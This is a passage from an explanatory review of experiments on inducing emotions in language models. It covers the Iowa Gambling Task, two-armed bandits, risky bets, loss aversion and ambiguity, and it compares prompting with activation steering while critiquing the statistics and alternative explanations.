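Exploration is easier to measure than depth of reasoning because repeated choices leave a record of which options a model tried. The options can also be emotionally neutral. Ho and colleagues studied induced emotion with a card game that psychologists have long used with people.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara and colleagues introduced the Iowa Gambling Task in 1994 to study poor decisions in people with damage to part of the front of the brain. The player starts with a loan of 2,000 dollars in play money and draws 100 cards from four decks. Every card brings a gain, but some also bring a loss. Nobody tells the player how the decks differ. *Seeing the forest through the trees* (Buelow, Okdie and Blaine, 2013) gives the gains, loss frequencies and results over ten cards for the standard game, and the losses in this table follow from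 those figures.

| Deck | Gain per card | Cards with a loss | Average loss on those cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 in 10 | 250 | −250 |
| B | 100 | 1 in 10 | 1,250 | −250 |
| C | 50 | 5 in 10 | 50 | +250 |
| D | 50 | 1 in 10 | 250 | +250 |

Decks A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much per card, and B can look good for a long time because it rarely loses. Researchers usually split the game into five blocks of 20 cards and calculate a net score for each block:

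$$N = (n_C + n_D) - (n_A + n_B)$$

Here $n_A$ is the number of cards drawn from deck A, and so on. A player who draws 14 good cards and 6 bad ones scores 8, and swapping one bad card for a good one adds 2 points. The score measures how well the player has learned, not how much the player explores. Someone who draws all 20 cards from D scores 20 and someone who draws all 20 from B scores −20, but neither has explored.

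*In the winning mood* (De Vries, Holland and Witteman, 2008) predicted that mood would matter in the second block, cards 21 to 40. By then people have usually had their first big losses, and they start to prefer the good decks before they can explain why. If happy people trust such gut feelings more than sad people do, they should draw more good cards at this stage.

In one experiment, 52 students watched a clip from either The Muppet Show or Schindler's List and then played a card game. In the second block, the happy students scored 6.17 on average and the sad ones 1.43, a difference of a little over two cards in 20. In another experiment, 32 students played a computer version of the game, and the scores were 3.55 and −1.71. A third study measured the mood of 53 students without trying to change it, and happier students again did better in that block. Mood made no reliable difference in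 the other blocks, except that the sad students in the computer version did better than the happy ones at the very end.

Mood-congruent memory doesn't easily explain this result. Sad players should remember their losses better, and the big losses came from the bad decks, so sadness should have led them to the good decks sooner. But de Vries and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone relied on gut feelings. They also had no neutral group, so we can't tell whether the happy students did unusually well or the sad ones did unusually badly.

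Later experiments on people don't clearly support the early effect. Buelow and colleagues showed 194 students pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures and found no effect of mood on the first 40 cards. The happy students drew 46.4 per cent of these cards from the good decks and the unhappy ones 46.9 per cent. A two-card advantage in the second block would have put the happy students about 5 points ahead. In the last 60 cards, the unhappy students drew more from deck C than the others but somewhat less from deck D, so they drew about as many good cards in total. In *Alcohol intoxication and negative mood similarly affect reward learning*, people in a bad mood drew an estimated 4.8 fewer good cards in the last 60 than people in a neutral mood, with a 95 per cent range from 9.7 fewer to none. A model that shows no mood effect on this game is therefore not clearly different from people.

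### Angry agents and neutral ones

Ho and colleagues used imagined scenes of about 100 words that did not name the emotion. In an angry example, a friend loses a job after months of hard work and the employer makes a sarcastic remark about it. The researchers inserted the scene into the conversation as the model's answer to "How are you feeling right now?" and then explained the game. Three people who read 80 such scenes identified the intended emotion 95 per cent of the time on average. Leaving out the word "anger" did little to hide the concept, since the example ends with frustration building in the narrator's chest.

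The four models in the main experiment were GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all small open models. Each played as three kinds of agent. The Query agent gave the model a list of its past choices and their results before every draw. The ReAct agent had the model write brief reasoning before each choice and kept that reasoning in the conversation. The Reflexion agent had the model keep a short memory of lessons and update it during play. Of the three, the Reflexion agents learned at the pace closest to people's.

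The researchers ran each of the 12 combinations of model and agent 18 times per condition. They focused on anger because the models' ratings of the angry scenes were strong and consistent. The detailed tests compare anger to no emotion, so they don't repeat de Vries's comparison of happy and sad players.

Anger had no reliable average effect. For each combination, the researchers tested the scores in the first block, the second block and both together, as well as the profit. Two of these 48 tests were significant at the 5 per cent threshold, both for Qwen3-4B with the ReAct agent. If anger had no effect, we would expect about 2.4 to be significant by chance.

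However, angry agents made less profit than neutral ones in 10 of the 12 combinations, and their net score over the first 40 cards averaged about 2 points lower, a difference of one card. This is weak evidence, because nobody predicted the pattern and all the combinations used the same series of payoffs. A single test that pooled all 12 would be more sensitive than 48 separate tests.

Ho and colleagues also calculated the smallest effect each test would detect four times out of five. For the Query and ReAct agents, this was between 1.2 and 4.6 points in a block, so these tests would probably have detected a difference as large as the one between de Vries's happy and sad students. For the Reflexion agents, it was 6.1 to 8.0 points, or three to four cards in 20. A human-sized effect could therefore most easily have gone undetected in the Reflexion agents, which learned most like people.

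### Fewer decks and earlier commitment

The researchers measured early exploration by counting how many different decks an agent tried in its first ten choices. The table shows how anger affected this number for the Query agents. The ranges are approximate and treat the 18 angry and 18 neutral runs as separate groups.

| Model | Effect of anger, $d$ | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.87 | −1.6 to −0.2 |
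| Qwen3-4B | −0.85 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| GPT-oss-20b | +0.33 | −0.3 to 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.56 | −0.1 to 1.2 |

Anger reduced exploration in the two Qwen models. The estimates for the other two are positive but compatible with no effect. With the ReAct and Reflexion agents, the effects were smaller and mostly negative. An effect of −0.87 with 18 runs per condition has a p-value of about 0.01, which rises to about 0.16 when multiplied by 12 to account for the 12 combinations. Either Qwen result could therefore be due to chance, although two similar results in related models are more convincing than one.

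A second measure was the round in which an agent first began to choose the same deck three times in a row. With the Query agent, Qwen2.5-7B reached this point about 11 rounds earlier when angry ($d = -1.29$, $p = 0.0003$), a result that remains clearly significant after the same correction. GPT-oss-20b reached it later when angry ($d = 0.85$). An agent that settles on one deck early has fewer choices left in which to try the others, so the two measures overlap and their agreement adds little evidence.

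Neither measure shows why an agent moved between decks. When Qwen2.5-7B played through the ReAct agent with no emotion induced, its net score and profit were both exactly zero in the first two blocks of every run. The simplest explanation is that it took the decks in turn and ignored what they paid. Such an agent tries all four decks within four choices and never commits to one, so it would get the highest exploration score on both measures.

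Ho and colleagues don't mention giving the neutral agents a matching text, so these effects may not come from anger. A Query agent rereads its whole prompt before every choice, and 100 extra words of any kind might make a small model more likely to repeat itself. The researchers also used happy, sad and anxious scenes but report exploration results only for anger. Comparing all four emotions on the same two measures would show whether the other scenes have the same effects.

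### Persisting after a bad start

Anger may also have made agents slower to recover from early mistakes. Ho and colleagues plotted the Reflexion agents' second-block scores against their first-block scores. After a bad first block, neutral agents tended to do better in the second than angry ones. The researchers describe this as anger making agents less sensitive to penalties. The pattern was significant only for GPT-oss-20b and was weak for Qwen3-4B.

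Testing it amounts to asking whether anger changes the slope of a line. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two scores and $A$ is 1 for angry agents and 0 for neutral ones, then

$$S_2 = a + b\,S_1 + c\,A + e\,A\,S_1$$

A positive $e$ means that an angry agent's later choices depend more on how it began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a$ is 8, $b$ is −0.2, $c$ is 0 and $e$ is 0.5. After a first block of −10, a neutral agent would score 10 in the second and an angry one 5. After a first block of +10, the neutral agent would score 6 and the angry one 11. Anger would lower the score after a bad start and raise it after a good one, with no effect on average.

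An agent that persists with bad decks may be ignoring its losses, but it may also be repeating its earlier choices. The net score can't distinguish these because it counts cards, not penalties. Researchers could instead look at what the agent does right after a large loss. If anger makes the agent less likely to change decks after a large loss but not after an ordinary win, it has become less sensitive to penalties in particular.

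For GPT-oss-20b with the Reflexion agent, the researchers also fitted a model of individual choices, which comes closer to separating exploration from other reasons for changing decks. The probability of choosing deck $d$ is

$$P(d) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mu_d + \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{n_d+1}}\right)$$

where $\mu_d$ is the average result from that deck so far and $n_d$ is the number of times the agent has tried it. A high $\beta$ means that the agent follows the averages closely, and a high $\gamma$ means that it is drawn to decks it knows less well. With two equally good decks, one tried 20 times and the other twice, an agent with a $\gamma$ of 2 picks the less familiar one about 67 per cent of the time.

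When angry, GPT-oss-20b had a lower $\beta$ in the third set of ten rounds and a higher $\gamma$ between rounds 20 and 40, though the researchers say only that $\gamma$ may have increased. On this measure, anger increased exploration, even though it was supposed to make the same model and agent stick to their choices. The two findings could both be true if the angry agents held on to bad decks in some runs and explored more in others, but together they don't show a single angry style of play.

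### Anxiety and the two slot machines

An older experiment seemed to show that anxiety makes a language model explore more. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) tested text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models, and reported the experiment in the first version of their paper, *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*. Ho and colleagues cite the paper under a later title without the word "exploration".

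The model first wrote about 100 words on something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or a fact it knew. It then played a two-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each game lasted ten choices, and the researchers ran 200 games with each of nine texts, three per condition. Because the texts about facts were neutral, this induction was better controlled than the one in the card game.

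They fitted this formula to the choices:

$$P(\text{first machine}) = \Phi\left(w_1 V + w_2\frac{V}{TU} + w_3\,RU\right)$$

$V$ is how much better the first machine seems so far, $TU$ is the total uncertainty about the two machines, and $RU$ is how much more uncertain the player is about the first machine than the second. The weight $w_1$ represents exploitation, or choosing what has paid best. $w_2$ represents random exploration, or choosing more haphazardly when there is more uncertainty, and $w_3$ represents directed exploration, a preference for the less familiar machine.

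Exploitation was lower after the anxious texts than after the happy ones, and both kinds of exploration were higher. But the first two weights both multiply $V$, so a rise in one can offset a fall in the other. With the reported values, the two changes cancel out when $TU$ is about 1.4, roughly its value once the model has tried each machine once. After the anxious texts, the model may therefore not have switched machines much more often, even though both exploration weights were higher.

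The comparison of exploration also left out the neutral texts, so it can't show whether anxiety raised exploration or happiness lowered it. The winnings suggest that the difference came from happiness. The model won 0.45 points more per choice after the happy texts than after the neutral ones, and 0.49 more than after the anxious ones, so winnings after the anxious and neutral texts differed by only about 0.04 points. Coda-Forno and colleagues describe that difference as not significant, although they print a p-value of 0.003 beside it, presumably by mistake.

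If happiness was responsible, the result is the opposite of Schwarz's prediction that happy people explore more. The researchers note that anxious people avoid uncertain options in some studies and value information more in others, so either more or less exploration would have resembled some human finding. Three texts per condition is also a very small sample, however many games the model plays with each.

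The same texts changed the model's answers to questions about social groups. One question described a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone, although nothing in the question gave the answer. The model chose the stereotyped answer more often after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones, and slightly more often after the happy ones. An emotional state that influences behavior should affect unrelated tasks like these two. But the neutral texts asked for a fact, which the researchers acknowledge may have better prepared the model for tasks that call for knowledge. After stating a fact, the model may be more likely to answer that it doesn't know when a question doesn't give the answer.

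### Exploration without any induced emotion

Words can change how much a model explores even when they aren't meant to induce an emotion. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose repeatedly among three options, and changed the options' names but not their payoffs. Some names were random strings such as "f4tjo5". Others were adjectives such as "phenomenal", "typical" and "repulsive", or ranks from "highest" to "lowest".

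Meaningful names reduced exploration. The models tended to choose an option whose name sounded good and stay with it. The table shows how this affected their scores when the options were clothes to recommend. A score of 0 means that the model always chose the best option, and 1 means that it always chose the worst. The best-sounding name belonged to the best option when names were "helpful" and to the worst option when they were "misleading".

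| Model | Random names | Adjectives, helpful | Adjectives, misleading | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

With misleading ranks, OLMo chose the worst option every time, even though each option's payoff was fixed in this test, so trying each one once would have revealed the best. Gemini mostly explored regardless of the names. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.00 and 1.00 is hard to attribute to chance.

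The emotional adjectives are a very direct form of content priming. An association between "phenomenal" and a high reward explains why the model preferred that option to the others, which a good mood caused by the word wouldn't explain.

Negative rewards had the opposite effect and increased exploration. In a separate test, Austin and colleagues fixed the model's first choice, set its reward to a value from −2 to 2, and recorded whether the model switched on its next turn. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch when the reward was below zero, and the change around zero was abrupt. For Gemini, the effect appeared only in the clothing task, with names that drew on general knowledge. The researchers' explanation is that the models have learned from their training text what rewards normally look like, so they treat a negative number as a bad result even when every other option is worse.

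Either effect could look like an emotional style in the card game. An angry scene might make a loss look worse, so the model would leave a deck sooner and seem more exploratory, as GPT-oss-20b did with the Query agent. Or the model may have learned from stories that angry people are stubborn, so it would settle on a deck early, as Qwen2.5-7B did. A change in exploration in either direction therefore doesn't rule out content priming.

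However, Austin and colleagues attached their words to the options, whereas Ho's scenes did not mention the decks. The experiment by Austin and colleagues shows that exploration is sensitive to content, but not that the idea of anger elsewhere in a prompt would be enough to change it. To test this, researchers would need to give the agents a plain description of anger as well as an angry scene.

Experimenters could also remove the losses. The worst card loses 1,150 dollars after its gain is counted, so reporting one total per card and adding 1,200 dollars to each would make every result positive without changing which decks are best. If angry agents still committed early, it could not be because anger changed how they treated negative numbers. A condition that instructs agents to explore would show whether the game can detect a change in exploration at all. In the semantic bandits, a warning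 about misleading names raised exploration only slightly, but adding "Make sure to explore" raised it a good deal.

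## Risk-taking in models with induced emotion

A model that turns down risks after a frightening story may have become more cautious, or it may just expect worse outcomes. If the story has activated associations with disaster, the model might advise a user against investing in a friend's café because it predicts that the café will close. Such associations can easily explain this change in the content of its predictions.

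Bets with stated odds are a better test, because the model doesn't have to estimate how likely it is to win. Comparing fear with anger also helps, because both are negative emotions, and if negative feeling simply spreads to other judgments, it should make a model cautious under both. In people, the evidence that fear leads to more cautious choices than anger is mixed.

### A certain sum or a gamble

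Tak and colleagues told models the odds and compared the two emotions. They had models choose between a certain 10, 20, 50 or 100 dollars and a gamble on a larger prize. The chance of winning was between 30 and 70 per cent, and the gamble's average payout was up to 15 per cent more or less than the certain sum. With no induced emotion, Qwen3-4B usually took the gamble when its average payout was higher than the certain sum and refused it when the payout was lower.

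When the prompt told the model to show fear, it almost never gambled, and asking for only mild fear didn't reliably change this. When the prompt told it to show anger, it gambled more, even when the certain sum was worth more, and its choices followed the expected values less closely. Steering had milder effects in the same directions. A model steered towards fear gambled less than usual but still gambled more often as the bets improved, unless the steering was very strong.

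Fear and anger are both negative, so their opposite effects on risk-taking count against spreading valence as the explanation. But we would also expect these effects if the model had learned from human writing that frightened people play safe and angry people are reckless. Qwen3-8B made such a link in one reasoning trace, where it had to show fear while choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It wrote "Fear makes people want security" and took the $100.

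The near-total refusal to gamble is also less extreme than it sounds, because none of the gambles was much better than the certain sum. If a frightened model treated a stated 60 per cent chance as 50 per cent, every gamble at those odds would lose a sixth of its value, and even the best would be worth about 4 per cent less than the certain sum. The model would refuse them all after becoming only a little more pessimistic. Stating the odds therefore reduces the problem of pessimistic estimates but doesn't remove it.

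### Pessimism or a dislike of risk

Tak and colleagues tried to measure pessimism directly by estimating how much weight the model gave to each stated probability. They used a standard formula from research on human choice:

$$w(p) = \exp\left[-\beta(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\right]$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability and $w(p)$ is the weight the model gives it. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the weight equals the stated probability, and Qwen3-4B came close to this with no induced emotion. Under prompted fear, even a high chance of winning received a low weight. Steered fear mainly reduced the weight of small and moderate chances, and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ rose with the strength of the steering.

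The paper shows most of the fitted curves only in graphs. The values in this table are invented, and they produce curves with roughly the shapes the paper describes.

| Stated chance of winning | No emotion ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1$) | Like steered fear ($\alpha = 1.5$, $\beta = 1.5$) | Like prompted fear ($\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 42% | 10% |
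| 70% | 70% | 73% | 23% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 54% |

The researchers also estimated how a prize's value to the model grew with its size. They assumed a prize of $G$ dollars has a value of $G^{\rho}$. If $\rho$ is 1, 20 dollars is worth twice as much as 10. If $\rho$ is below 1, 20 dollars is worth less than twice as much, which makes gambling less attractive. Qwen3-4B had a $\rho$ of about 1 with no induced emotion. Under steered fear, $\rho$ fell smoothly from about 0.95 to about 0.8 as the steering became stronger. At 0.95, a 50% chance of winning 20.74 dollars is worth the same to the model as a certain 10 dollars. At 0.8, the prize would have to be 23.78 dollars.

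These two measurements can't show whether fear made the model pessimistic or changed how it valued money. A model that takes the odds at face value is indifferent between the gamble and a certain sum $S$ when

$$S = p^{1/\rho}\,G$$

If $\rho$ is 0.8, the model is indifferent at the same sum as a model that values every dollar equally but treats an even chance as $0.5^{1.25}$, or about 42 per cent. With the weighting formula included, we can estimate only the ratio of $\beta$ to $\rho$ from these sums, not either number alone. So the falling $\rho$ is not a separate sign of caution, and the frightened model may simply have expected to lose more often.

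### Coin flips with losses

The same problem affects the test of loss aversion, which is a tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Tak and colleagues offered models a coin flip that would win between 5 and 14 dollars or lose between 5 and 14. Refusing cost nothing. They then estimated which combinations the model would accept half the time and fitted a line:

$$G = c + \lambda L$$

$L$ is the possible loss, and $G$ is the smallest gain for which the model would risk that loss. $\lambda$ is how much the required gain rises with each extra dollar of loss, and $c$ is an extra gain the model requires before it will risk losing anything.

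Qwen3-4B had a $\lambda$ of about 1 with no induced emotion, so it showed little sign of loss aversion. Steering it towards fear raised $\lambda$ to about 1.5 at the higher strengths and also raised $c$. The rise in $\lambda$ alone makes a large difference. Of the 100 possible coin flips, 45 have a gain larger than the loss, but only 21 have a gain at least 1.5 times as large.

This could reflect a new sensitivity to losses, but pessimism could also produce it. A model that weighs gains and losses equally and expects to win with probability $q$ accepts a bet when $qG$ is greater than $(1-q)L$, so its $\lambda$ is $(1-q)/q$. A frightened model that treated a coin flip as a 40 per cent chance of winning would have a $\lambda$ of 1.5 and look loss-averse without giving losses extra weight.

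Prompted fear made the model refuse every coin flip, including one that would win 14 dollars or lose 5. Pessimism alone would explain that refusal only if the model put its chance of winning below 26 per cent. This is stronger evidence of extreme caution than the refusals in the first test. Because the model refused every bet, $\lambda$ could not be estimated, so the researchers drew a substitute line just above the best bet it had refused. The slope of that line is about 2.9, but it comes from the range of bets on offer and does not measure how sensitive the model was to larger losses.

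Researchers could distinguish pessimism from caution by asking a frightened model to predict how many of 100 coin flips it would win, and then offering it bets on them. If it predicted 50 but bet as though it expected to win 40, we would have some reason to think its way of deciding had changed. The prediction would be imperfect evidence, because a model can state the right odds without using them to decide.

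### The other models

The pattern in Qwen3-4B did not take the same form in every model. In the coin-flip test, several models that didn't write out their reasoning seemed more willing to accept a bet as the possible loss grew. Tak and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand the task.

Qwen3-8B, when prompted to show fear, gambled so rarely that the researchers could not fit a stable curve. But steering doesn't always give smoother or more readable results than prompting. For Olmo3-7B with written reasoning, prompting separated the curves for the value of money more cleanly than steering did. In the coin-flip test, prompted fear mainly raised the gain that model required before it would risk anything, while steered fear changed the balance between that requirement and its sensitivity to losses.

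### Sadness and the unknown urn

Most of the results so far fit a link between fear and avoiding risk. This link makes it harder to explain how sadness affects choices under ambiguity, where the odds are unknown. Tak and colleagues had models choose between two urns of 50 balls each, with a prize for drawing a red ball. One urn held 25 red balls and 25 black, and the other held red and black balls in unstated proportions. People usually prefer the urn with known odds, but in the human research that Tak and colleagues cite, sadness weakened this preference.

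Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, a much stronger preference than people typically show. Prompting Qwen3-4B to show sadness slightly strengthened the preference. Steering it towards sadness weakened the preference, especially when the prize was large, and stronger steering weakened it further. Steering also weakened the preference in Olmo3-7B with written reasoning. Qwen3-8B behaved erratically.

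Steering the model toward sadness made it favor the unknown urn more. Gloomy associations should have had the opposite effect, since a pessimist would expect that urn to hold few red balls. A familiar stereotype is also an unlikely explanation, because few stories link sadness with a taste for unknown odds. The prompted model, which could draw openly on what it had learned about sad people, favored the unknown urn less. Content priming predicts the steering result less well than any other result on risk.

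Random errors explain the shift much more easily. When a model almost always chooses the known urn, nearly any disturbance will make it choose the unknown one more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model chooses the known urn 95 per cent of the time, and steering then makes it pick an urn at random 30 per cent of the time. It would then choose the known urn about 82 per cent of the time and seem less averse to ambiguity. Errors alone don't obviously explain why the effect was largest for big prizes, but Tak and colleagues did not steer with random directions, so nobody knows how much of the shift a random disturbance would cause.

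There is some evidence that induced emotion disturbed the models' choices. Tests of consistency included whether a model picked the same option when the order changed, and whether it avoided circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Both prompting and steering made Qwen3 slightly less consistent, and stronger inductions had larger effects.

A small change to the urns would distinguish errors from a real change in attitude. If the known urn held only 20 red balls, a model that treated the unknown urn as roughly even should choose the unknown urn most of the time, while a model that chose at random would pick each urn about half the time.

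### Does steering resemble feeling an emotion?

Tak and colleagues compare prompting to theorising about an emotion and steering to simulating it, partly because the two methods produced different patterns of results. Prompting the model with fear made it refuse almost every gamble, as though it were applying a rule that frightened people don't gamble. Steering it towards fear made it reluctant to gamble, but how reluctant still depended on the payoff, as it might for a frightened person.

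But steering can produce graded changes without any emotion. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) changed Llama-3.3-70B's willingness to take risks in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. They offered it 50 tokens for certain or an even chance of a larger number of tokens. A player who cared only about the average payoff would switch to the gamble when the prize passed 100 tokens, but the unmodified model switched at about 125.

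Telling the model that it was "barely risky" had no effect, but telling it that it was "slightly risky" made it gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens, even though a gamble for 20 tokens is worth 10 on average. When the researchers instead strengthened two internal features related to risk, the prize at which the model switched to gambling moved to about 75 tokens at one setting and to between 65 and 70 at a stronger one.

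They had even finer control with a direction that separated the model's risky choices from its safe ones. By adjusting the steering strength, they could place the switching point almost anywhere between 30 and 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2. Although nothing in these experiments mentioned fear, the effects followed the same pattern as in the emotion experiments, sudden with prompts and gradual with steering.

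A simple approximation shows why. In the formula for choosing a gamble, $b$ is the model's general leaning towards gambling. If that leaning depends roughly linearly on the hidden state, then adding a direction with strength $s$ gives

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \sigma(\tau\,\Delta EV + b + ks)$$

The number $k$ measures how strongly the direction pushes the model towards gambling, and is negative if the direction discourages gambling. As $s$ increases, the model gambles less but still responds to expected value, because $\tau$ stays the same. Any direction with a negative $k$ would have this effect, whether it represents fear, caution or dislike of the word "gamble". A gradual drop in gambling that still depends on the payoff is therefore poor evidence that a model is simulating fear.

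Prompts sometimes change a model's choices gradually. Fan and colleagues also had the model decide whether to accept an offered share of 100 tokens, with both players getting nothing if it refused. They gave the model worked examples with reasoning and varied how many ended in acceptance. Its minimum acceptable offer moved gradually between about 10 and 40 tokens. The same technique hardly affected the lottery, where the switching point stayed between 97 and 101 tokens. So the shape of the effect depends on both the method and the task, and it doesn't show which psychological process the model resembles.

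Steering also didn't consistently match human behaviour more closely. In another experiment by Tak and colleagues, models stated the most they would pay for everyday objects such as mugs and the least they would accept to sell them. In the human study that the experiment was based on, sadness raised buying prices and lowered selling prices, while disgust lowered both. The table gives the average prices in dollars for Qwen3-4B.

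| Induction | Buying price | Selling price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.89 | 5.17 |
| Prompted sadness | 7.44 | 4.45 |
| Steered sadness | 9.95 | 5.21 |
| Prompted disgust | 4.82 | 3.18 |
| Steered disgust | 10.14 | 4.12 |

Prompting the model to feel disgust lowered both its buying and selling prices, as disgust does in people. Steering it toward disgust raised its buying price by more than 2 dollars, and so did steering it toward sadness. If steering simulated the two emotions, we would expect them to affect buying prices differently. The similar increases could come from the unpleasantness the two emotions share, or from steering disrupting the model whatever the emotion. Even before any emotion was induced, the model did not show the usual human tendency to ask more for something one owns than one would pay for it.

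### Fear and anger in strategic games

Steering a model in random directions can show how much of an effect comes simply from disturbing the model. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* included random directions in its main comparison, which covered 23 models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer. The models made decisions in seven kinds of strategic game, set in board-game diplomacy, a computer war game and various occupations. The researchers steered the models towards six emotions, using directions derived from descriptions of emotional events.

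They measured how far each decision moved, as a share of the range of possible answers. If $y_0$ is the decision without steering, $y_e$ the decision with it and $R$ the range, the two measures are

$$\text{movement} = \text{average of } \frac{|y_e - y_0|}{R}, \qquad \text{human match} = \text{average of } \frac{d\,(y_e - y_0)}{R}$$

The number $d$ is 1 if research on people suggests the emotion should raise the answer, −1 if it suggests the emotion should lower the answer, and 0 if there is no clear expectation. The table gives results for five of the models when they did not write out their reasoning.

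| Model | Movement, emotion directions | Movement, random directions | Human match, emotion directions | Human match, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.346 | 0.349 | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.074 | 0.001 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.074 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.158 | 0.162 | 0.018 | −0.001 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

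Random directions moved the decisions about as far as emotion directions did, so the size of a change is no evidence that emotion caused it. Unlike the random ones, the emotion directions tended slightly to move decisions the way we would expect from humans. We would expect this tendency from either an affective state or learned links, and it was almost absent in Gemma. The match with humans would be fairly small even in a very human-like model, because $d$ is 0 for many combinations of emotion and game.

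The best matches, over 0.33 in a few models, were in the ultimatum game, in which a player can reject an unfair share. The game is famous, so models may have learned its emotional effects from their training data.

The escalation game is a better test of fear and anger. Players keep raising their bids to avoid wasting what they have already committed, and the researchers expected anger to make models persist and fear to make them stop. Steering often changed the models' decisions considerably, but the human match was between −0.015 and 0.022 in all but one model. That model reached only 0.067, and only with written reasoning. So these models did not show the clear contrast between fear and anger that Tak and colleagues found with simple bets.

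The steering may not have induced fear, however. The researchers steered one layer at a time in Qwen2.5 models and asked which emotion the model was in. At a strength of 1, fear was not the most probable answer in any of the 88 layers, and at 40 it was the most probable in only 7. Anger was the most probable in 20 layers at a strength of 1. The main experiments steered many layers at once, at strengths up to 1.5, so this check doesn't directly measure how frightened those models were, but it makes the missing effect of fear less informative.

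Writing out the reasoning increased the movement in 18 of the 23 models. The researchers suggest that an emotional bias grows stronger as the model reasons, and they found that Qwen3's longer traces were associated with more emotional words and larger changes in decisions. But random directions also had larger effects when the same models reasoned at length, so reasoning seems to amplify disturbances in general. For Qwen3-4B, movement rose from 0.158 to 0.239 with the emotion directions and from 0.162 to 0.245 with the random ones. The exact figures warrant some caution because, with written reasoning, the average for random directions exceeded the average for emotion directions by 0.005 to 0.008 in every model, which is oddly regular for so many separate measurements.

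### Learned links between fear and caution

The contrast between fear and anger is clearest in simple bets. Spreading valence can't explain it because both emotions are negative, but learned associations can, since fiction and psychology papers link fear with caution and anger with recklessness.

The wording of the bets makes such links easy to use. In a sample prompt from Tak and colleagues, one option begins with "Gamble" and the other offers money "for certain". The coin-flip bets are also labeled "gamble". A model that associates fear with avoiding gambles could follow these labels without taking into account how the outcomes vary.

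Researchers could describe the same bets without words like "gamble". For example, a delivery firm might choose between a road that always takes 50 minutes and one that takes 20 or 70 depending on a drawbridge, with the chance of each stated. Researchers could also make the familiar option the variable one, so that a habit of choosing what sounds safe would lead the model towards the risk. If fear still made the model prefer the predictable road, and anger still made it prefer the variable one, the reason could not be a link between fear and the word "gamble". It could still be a broader link between fear and certainty, so the test would need to include choices that people seldom describe as frightening or reckless.
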